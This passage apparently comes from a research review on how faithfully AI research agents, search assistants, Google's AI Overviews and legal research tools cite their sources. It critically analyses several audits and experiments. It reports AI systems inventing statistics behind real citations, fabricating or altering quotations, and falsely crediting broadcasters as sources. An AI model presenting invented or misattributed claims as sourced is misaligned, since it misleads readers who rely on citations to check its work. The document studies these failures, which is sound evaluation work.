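The effect of the orchestrator's role is harder to separate from the effect of its model. Hallucinations made up 31% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator and 79% of those by its researcher, but the orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and the researcher on a small open model. MS-Agent also gives its orchestrator the strongest model. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would require running the same system with one model in every role.

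TrajectoryKit comes close to that, since all its agents run on gpt-oss-20b. The error rate was 14.9% for the searcher, 50.0% for the researcher and 92.5% for the orchestrator. In this system at least, assembling the report was the hardest job. This suggests that the orchestrators in the other two systems do well because of their models. But we can't tell from one system with a weak model how GPT-5.2 would perform as a researcher.

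### From the report back to the error

Much of what an agent writes never reaches the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues start with the finished report. They check each sentence that needs a citation against the copies of the cited pages saved in the system's log. When a sentence fails, they run the local test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made an error, the search ends there. Otherwise, they move to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeat the test until they find an error or reach a source page.

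| System | Citation recall (%) | Errors starting at the orchestrator (%) | Errors starting elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | Researcher 14.8, searcher 0.4 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | Reporter 47.4 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100.0 | none |

In AI-Q, a recall of 58.7% means that about 41 of every 100 sentences needing citations fail. If each has one error, the traced shares divide them roughly like this:

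| Where the error began | Hallucinations | Citation mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| Researcher | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 28 | 41 |

The orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as the researcher, but it causes most of the failures because it writes every sentence that the reader sees. All its errors reach the report, while many of the researcher's remain in unused notes. The 35 failures in 100 are close to the 30.9% error rate in the orchestrator's sampled sentences, so the two analyses are consistent.

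The direction of the search increases the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it without the link, the search stops at the missing link and never reaches the invention. The orchestrator is also blamed when it uses a claim that the researcher left uncited. A perfect orchestrator would therefore prevent fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some of the sentences it repaired would still be based on the researcher's faulty notes.

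The researcher's share of the errors is surprisingly small. The orchestrator handled 65 of every 100 sentences correctly, and only about six of those 65 (9%) inherited an error from the researcher, although 70.8% of the researcher's own sentences had one. The orchestrator may favour the better-supported notes. The two error rates also aren't directly comparable, because Hirsch and colleagues checked the researcher's sentences against the search results it received, but checked the final sentences against the full pages. A statement that was on the page but missing from the search results could fail the first check and pass the second.

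MS-Agent's low recall is partly due to a formatting fault. Some of its final reports cite a note's internal code, which readers can't open, instead of a web page. Hirsch and colleagues discard these citations even when the note supported the sentence. Citation mistakes of various kinds made up 99% of the orchestrator's errors.

TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious, since 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, a measure of report quality, so a developer relying on that score would have missed the difference.

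### How a vague sentence hid an invention

One of the paper's error chains began when a question led AI-Q to Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service that runs software on groups of machines and can add or remove machines as demand changes. The researcher's note described how to schedule these changes daily or weekly and gave the commands. It cited Google's official page on automatic scaling, but that page included neither the procedure nor its command options.

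The orchestrator left out the commands but kept the citation, writing that GKE offered "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities". It passed the local test because the note supported this sentence. The error became visible only when the search moved back to the researcher.

The error was harder to catch in the shorter sentence than in the original. An engineer could have run the invented command and seen it fail, but "managed capabilities" isn't a command anyone can run. The link also led to a real Google page on the right subject. The invented Space Force claim reached the report in the same way.

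AI-Q's built-in citation check would not stop either claim, because it guards only against invented links. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, software compares every address in the finished report with a list of the sources retrieved during the run and removes citations that don't match. NVIDIA also describes a later design in which a separate writer produces the final text, so the orchestrator's share of 84.7% applies only to the version that Hirsch and colleagues tested.

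### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies separately. AI-Q's researcher normally sends the orchestrator a note with excerpts from the cited pages attached. In the first, they removed the note and sent only the excerpts. In the second, they kept the note but added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

They tested both on all 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. The unmodified system's recall was 64.5% on this larger set, compared with 58.7% on the original 20 questions. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a result would vary by chance.

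| Version | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Each remedy raised recall by about five percentage points without a clear effect on quality. These gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors, so they could be partly luck. The 6.5-point rise in precision from the excerpts is somewhat better established.

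If the excerpts did help, the size of the gain makes sense. About 15% of AI-Q's errors began with the researcher, and 35.5 of every 100 sentences failed. Removing only the researcher's errors would therefore have raised recall by about 5.3 points. Hirsch and colleagues didn't trace the remaining errors after this change, so the excerpts may also have helped the orchestrator cite more accurately.

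They traced the errors that remained after the new instruction. Sentences that had lost their citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation mistakes as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. Its other citation mistakes (incomplete citations and the use of uncited notes) must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47% of its errors. Hallucinations rose from 30% to 40% of a smaller total, so their number probably changed little. The instruction mostly made the orchestrator attach more links, and hallucinations need a different remedy.

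### Catching errors between agents

Another option is to check each agent's output before the next agent uses it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that wrote reports from company filings. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Singh and Pawar added the false figures just after the researcher's step, and the later agents never saw the filings.

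GPT-4o, also working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final text. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents build on them. In their example, the analyst turns an inflated cost for Boeing into a growth rate, and the writer attributes it to supply problems. A checker then has to undo the calculation to find the mistake. But the percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any whose figure was no longer in the text. In a later run without any checks, nearly 40% of the planted errors had disappeared by the end, so part of the apparent decline in detection may come from figures that the later agents left out.

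That later run was part of an experiment on when to check:

| Checking | Errors surviving in the final report (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| Once, at the end | 58.4 |
| After every handoff | 16.2 |

The benefit of checking at handoffs is large, but the comparison with a final check is unfair because the checks between agents passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors. A final check that could send the report back for repair might have done much better. The software also compared figures with known correct values, which aren't available when a system researches a new question. Such a system would have to compare each note with the source page, and claims in prose are harder to match than numbers.

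In 87 of 266 interventions, the correction removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one. The corrections also lowered the reports' score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. All the agents ran on models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, that are now well behind the best.

Researchers can rarely run such experiments on commercial services, which don't release complete logs. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues reconstructed the visible steps of five services, including OpenAI's and Google's, from their web interfaces, and added an open-source system from Salesforce. They used 100 questions chosen to provoke errors, so their error rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Between 10 and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7 to 21% cited the wrong page when a different retrieved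 page supported the claim. Changing the citation would repair between a third and two-thirds of the claims in these two groups, depending on the system, so citation mistakes are a large part of the problem in commercial products as well as in AI-Q.

Zhan and colleagues also looked for errors that led to later ones. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these occurred in the first third of the run. The researchers interpret this as early mistakes cascading through the research, but the figure is weak evidence for that, because an error can affect only what comes after it. If two errors happened at random times, the earlier one would fall in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). Searches and other actions built on an earlier hallucination were also rare, at less than 2% of all actions in every system where the researchers could observe them.

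### Damage from repeated editing

Agents can also introduce errors into correct sentences while revising a draft. The orchestrators in AI-Q and MS-Agent edit the report before they finish, and each revision in TrajectoryKit replaces the entire draft. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens to documents that models edit many times.

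The researchers paired each editing task with an instruction that reversed it, so a perfect model would reproduce the original document. In one pair, the model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and used software to compare the final content with the original, ignoring changes in formatting. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

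After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. About 80% of the damage came from single round trips in which the document lost at least 10 points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs and Gemini in 38%, so someone who inspected a few good results could easily overestimate a model's reliability. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing.

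Long documents and unneeded related files, both common in research, made the losses worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91.4% of the content in 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% in 10,000-token documents. Removing related files that the task didn't require raised GPT-5.4's average from 71.5% to 77.8%. The four OpenAI models tested with tools to edit files and run code scored six points lower on average with the tools than without them.

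These percentages don't predict how much a research report would lose. Many of the tasks involved reorganising a whole document, which is harder than correcting a paragraph, and the study did not test whether citations stayed with the right claims. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later note by the same team, describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simple set of tools and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. Of the three research systems, TrajectoryKit is closest to what Laban and colleagues tested because it replaces the full draft, while MS-Agent's orchestrator replaces only selected passages.

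## Audits of search assistants used by the public

Most AI answers that people see come from free chat assistants and the summaries above Google's search results. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These answers are much shorter than research reports, so people can judge whole answers by hand, although some took journalists several hours to judge.

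### Journalists as judges

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 core questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

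Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an accuracy problem as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The published percentages cover the 2,709 answers to the core questions, and 45% of those had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

| Answers with a significant problem (%) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
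|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Facts, leaving quotations aside | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Quotations (of answers that had any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Missing context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 31% includes more than answers with unsupported claims, because journalists marked an answer down for sourcing if a cited page lacked the claim or if the answer had no links to specific pages. Gemini gave no such links in 42% of its answers. It produced 57% of all the answers with a significant sourcing problem, while about 18% of the other three assistants' combined answers had one.

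The wording of the prompt may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. Typically it wrote "according to" a broadcaster and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded to the request for a broadcaster's sources by naming the broadcaster without finding any. People who asked the same question without requesting a broadcaster's sources might have seen fewer false attributions.

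This study judged accuracy by whether an answer was true on the day it was given, not by whether it matched its source. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The claim may have matched the article, but it was nearly 20 years out of date. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual errors, which also shows how widely sourcing and accuracy can differ.

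The journalists' standards probably varied. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU warns against using these figures to compare countries or languages. Project teams reviewed every problem a journalist had rated significant, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch problems the journalist missed. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

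The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with the assistants for audiences and are pressing regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have judged all four harshly. Readers can check the published examples for this by comparing the assistant's words with the source.

### Quotations, context and opinion

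Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with it. One of the worst was Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, which quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, she had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Several words were replaced with near-synonyms, as if the model had paraphrased her and then added quotation marks. The same answer included two other quotations, attributed to the union and the city council, that the BBC could not find in the cited pages or anywhere else.

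Correct numbers can give the opposite impression when context is missing. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source reported that researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implies a share of 11%, but the source supports a share of 86% of the events studied. A checker that looked only for the numbers 25 and 219 in the source would miss the error. It would also have to notice that researchers had analysed only 29 of the 219 events.

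Copilot had the most trouble with context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them. The journalists caught this omission because one of their questions was whether the answer gave enough context and the relevant perspectives.

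Presenting opinion as fact was less common but is also hard for software to detect. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The claim came from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot did not attribute it to him. An automated checker would probably find the words in the cited interview and mark the sentence as supported. In other answers, assistants attributed opinions to the broadcasters that had reported them. Gemini, for example, listed SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister.

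### Change since the first round

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the second. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3% of answers, missing context from 22% to 13%, and accuracy problems from 31% to 25%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 14 points, but the two rounds also differed in their questions and in the versions of the assistants tested. The organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, on which assistants do badly. That would have made the later results look better. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all four assistants in the second, which probably made the later results look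 worse. The assistants probably did improve, but the comparison can't show by how much.

The models are now old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. However, no 2026 round appears to have followed, and Advanced Television was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

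### Tests of whether assistants credit the right source

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a narrower test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Over 1,600 queries, the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Because the tools only had to identify each article, these figures don't measure how often an assistant misstates the contents of an article it has found.

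Nobody appears to have repeated the Tow test in 2026 either. The closest recent work on news is *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), which asked four models with web search about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. Only 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. These figures also measure whether answers credit their sources, and an answer that names the right newspaper could still misreport what it published.

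The Canadian results fit the EBU's suggestion that Gemini falsely credited broadcasters because the prompts asked for their sources. When the prompt didn't ask for sources, Gemini named a Canadian source in only 2% of its answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Bridgman and Owen used a later version of Gemini, through Google's developer interface instead of the consumer app.

Newer chatbots also seem better at rejecting falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test measured whether answers were true rather than whether they matched their sources, but it is a reason to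 look closely at those summaries.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary, written by a version of Google's Gemini model, that appears above the ordinary search results. Google says that more than two billion people see them. It has also said they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from retrieved pages. Two audits published in 2026 compared overviews with the pages they cite, and their estimates differed widely.

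For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those worded as questions. The researchers split the overviews into individual claims, then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compare 98,020 claims with the text of every page cited in the same overview.

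| Verdict | Claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (A page gave this time for 2025.) |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4 | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (Another page dated it to 2023.) |
| Contradicted | 2.7 | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (The pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.) |
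| Not addressed in the retrieved text | 7.0 | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims rated unsupported. Counting the Oscars example as supported was generous, since a careful reader would not accept a page about 2025 as evidence of a finishing time for 2026. If every claim in its group were counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%. Overviews averaged about 13 claims, and 58% had at least one that was unsupported.

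Other features of the audit make overviews look worse than they are. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live feeds, and the numbers had often changed by the time the researchers' software fetched the cited weather pages. The software also didn't read social media and video pages, which made up 14% of the citations. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported.

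For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians list what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point in the overviews as one statement and checked it only against the pages attached to it.

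Agnoli and colleagues could check just over half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% made factual claims without any citation, and the rest were headings, conversational remarks or statements that might have depended on an unreadable page. HallOumi, an open model built for verifying claims, classified 47.1% of the 12,175 checkable statements as supported. After correcting for HallOumi's known errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% were supported. In one example of an unsupported statement, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

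The 56.7% excludes statements for which Google gave no citation. If these count as failures, as they do in citation recall, the share of factual statements supported by the cited pages is only about 40%.

### Why the two estimates differ

The two audits put support at 89.0% and 56.7%, a gap of 32 points. They differ in at least six ways:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Likely effect on the gap |
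|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Health questions averaging 44 words | Larger |
| Pages checked | All pages cited in the overview | Only pages attached to the statement | Larger |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point | Uncertain |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1, slightly too generous | HallOumi, too strict | Larger, mostly corrected |
| Unreadable pages | Claim may count as unsupported | Statement dropped unless another page supports it | Probably smaller |
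| Date | March and April 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown |

The choice of pages matters because each overview cites about eight. If an overview attaches a claim to the wrong one of those pages, Xu and colleagues pass the claim and Agnoli and colleagues fail it. Zhan and colleagues found this fault in 7 to 21% of claims from the commercial research agents they examined. A similar rate in overviews would explain much of the gap.

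Splitting sentences into atomic claims can also hide conflation of sources. For example, the invented sentence "In a trial of 1,900 adults, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo" may be split into a claim about the trial's size, which Trial B supports, and a claim about blood pressure, which Trial A supports. Both claims pass, although neither trial had both that size and that result. HallOumi checks whole sentences, so it could catch the mistake. But it requires all the support to be in one stretch of one page, so it could also reject an accurate sentence that draws on both trials. Agnoli and colleagues' rule for longer statements is lenient, since a statement passes if half of its factual sentences do.

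Unreadable pages are a poor explanation for the gap between the two audits' support rates. They lower Xu and colleagues' rate, so reading them would probably widen the gap. The health audit excluded 2,618 statements because of unreadable pages. Even if every one of those statements had support, HallOumi's uncorrected rate would rise only from 47.1% to 56.5%.

Agnoli and colleagues think that their harder questions and different verifier explain much of the gap, but their data only modestly support the role of difficulty. HallOumi's support rate was 52.2% for the least complex questions and 46.3% for the most complex. It was 49.9% for single questions of 44 words or fewer. The health topic doesn't explain the gap, because health had the highest support rate of any category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8% of claims, though only 74 of their overviews were about health.

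A third analysis makes the questions look more important. In April 2026, the *New York Times* published an evaluation by Oumi, the company that developed the verifier HallOumi. Agnoli and colleagues report that HallOumi found support for 67% of the statements in that evaluation, 20 points more than in their own audit. If HallOumi was as strict on Oumi's material as on the health answers, the same correction would raise 67% to about 86%, close to Xu and colleagues' 89%. That assumption is untested. A verifier can be stricter on one subject than on another, and Oumi may have matched statements to pages differently.

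The agreement would suggest that overviews are fairly faithful on everyday searches and much less so on the personal health questions in HealthBench. But both higher estimates date from the spring and the lower one from September, so Google could have changed the system in between. Researchers would need to send both sets of questions to Google on the same day and score all the overviews with one method to separate these explanations. An easier first step would be to check the existing health statements against every page cited in the same overview, which would show how much of the gap comes from citations attached to the wrong statement.

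The audits also seem to disagree about the quality of the cited pages, because they compared those pages with different sets of search results. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues found that overviews cite more credible websites than those on the whole first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited pages with only the top five results, which scored slightly higher on four of six measures of quality. When Xu and colleagues also limited their comparison to the top five, the ordinary results were very slightly more credible than the websites cited in overviews.

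Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of a cited source and whether the overview's claims matched it, so citing more credible sources would not necessarily make overviews more faithful.

### Better support did not mean better medical answers

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' lists. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific claim to avoid because it was wrong or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

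Overviews whose statements matched their cited pages scored no higher on accuracy and completeness than those whose statements didn't (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so a faithful overview would repeat their faults.
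- Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, so the retrieved pages have little effect on its advice.
- Gemini may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it, which would make the citations post-rationalised.

More than one of these explanations could be true. The last two fit together well, because a model that answers from training but has to cite something must find its citations afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues note that their data can't distinguish between the explanations. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without search.

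The way the study measured accuracy may be enough to explain the result. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. Omissions don't affect the support rate, so an overview could have a perfect support rate and still lose most of those points.

The support rates for individual overviews are also imprecise, because each overview had only about four checkable statements and HallOumi disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements. Errors of that size make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

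So the finding is weak evidence that the retrieved pages don't affect Gemini's advice. It does show that an overview can match its sources and still be a poor medical answer. Researchers would have to compare individual statements to find out whether unsupported ones are more likely to be wrong. For example, they could check whether the cited pages contain the harmful claims that physicians had warned against.

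## Expert review in law and medicine, and the human error rate

Legal citations take training to check because a court opinion includes not only the court's decision but also each side's arguments, earlier rulings and rules that the court goes on to reject. A sentence can match words in the opinion and still state the opposite of what the court decided. A checker has to find the holding, the point of law that the court settled.

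### Legal research tools, checked by hand

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three research tools sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool retrieves documents from its publisher's database and uses them to write an answer. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

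The researchers wrote 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024, they pasted the queries into each tool by hand, then read the answers and the sources. Another rater, using only the written rules, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of them.

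Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer *misgrounded* if it supports a key claim with a source that it misinterprets or that doesn't apply. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is misgrounded or contains a false statement. It counts as incomplete if the tool refuses to answer, doesn't address the question or gives no citation for its key claims.

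| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but giving few complete answers kept its rate down. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that nearly half of its complete answers were faulty. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents.

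Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, the share of Lexis+ AI answers with errors would rise from 21% to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

None of these figures measures how often answers misreport a source. The researchers asked whether the source was good law, so a tool that accurately reports an overruled case fails. That is the right question for a lawyer, but it is stricter than asking whether the tool reported the source accurately. The figures also aren't rates of invented cases, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on legal hallucinations, describes them as "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses".

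### Real cases with the wrong holding

Westlaw's tool wrote that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of part of the loan money. It attributed this rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court had held the opposite, that "any part of the property" refers to what the banks lost and not to the collateral. In another answer, the tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the opinion was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

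Lexis+ AI accurately described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. A checker that compared the description with the opinion's account of the law would probably pass it.

Magesh and colleagues could suggest likely causes because the tools list the documents they retrieve. Errors of reasoning, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of those by Lexis+ AI, or about 20 and 5 of every 100 queries. These errors are the closest to misreporting a source. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, at 47%. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term.

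Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. The researchers suspect that it wrote the text first and then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, it dropped the citations but kept the claims, so the statements most likely to be false were the hardest to check.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't built for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The Stanford group answered that the company had denied its requests for access to the Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters then granted access to that product, which it had recommended, and the researchers found that it hallucinated nearly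 twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

In its reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, where two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It suggested that the Stanford queries included types its customers rarely ask. This objection is partly valid, since Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But the tools did best on the false-premise questions, which are the least like a lawyer's normal work. Thomson Reuters also didn't define accuracy in its reply, so the 90% may include correct answers with the wrong citation.

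LexisNexis defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. It promised that all linked citations were "hallucination-free", meaning each link leads to a real document, but "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whatever the question.

Thomson Reuters has since changed its view of misattribution. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that a wrong reference in a correct answer carries little risk, because researchers notice it when they read the case. Alexander wrote for the same company in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026) that misattribution can be more dangerous than fabrication, because everything about the citation looks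 credible. Both can be right, because only Dahn assumes that the lawyer opens every case.

Software can't yet replace a lawyer in checking citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from real court opinions and changed only the page number, so that each pointed to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5.4 still accepted 40% of them when it was given the text of the wrong page and used high reasoning effort.

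### Later tests of legal tools

Since the Stanford test, LexisNexis has released Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters has released CoCounsel (August 2025), as LLRX notes in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* The 2024 rates are therefore out of date, and few newer independent tests exist. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so their results don't form a trend.

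*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), by Afane, Hariri and colleagues, is the closest follow-up and tests the same vendors on a different task. It uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Many of Westlaw's errors were misattributions. For example, when asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, its tool wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, often citing laws that allow deductions for child support. The tool's input box accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background to each question.

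The answer key came from US Department of Labor attorneys, who spend six months compiling it. When the researchers' own tool, STARA, appeared to find 181 rules that didn't exist, a manual check showed that 135 were real and the attorneys had missed them. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues didn't recalculate the commercial tools' scores, but changing 135 of the 1,647 answers could raise either score by at most eight points.

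Alexander reports that in Thomson Reuters's own, more recent test of CoCounsel, lawyers reviewed its work on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each. They preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The company's evaluation separates misattribution from fabrication and from missing citations, but Alexander doesn't give a rate for any of the three.

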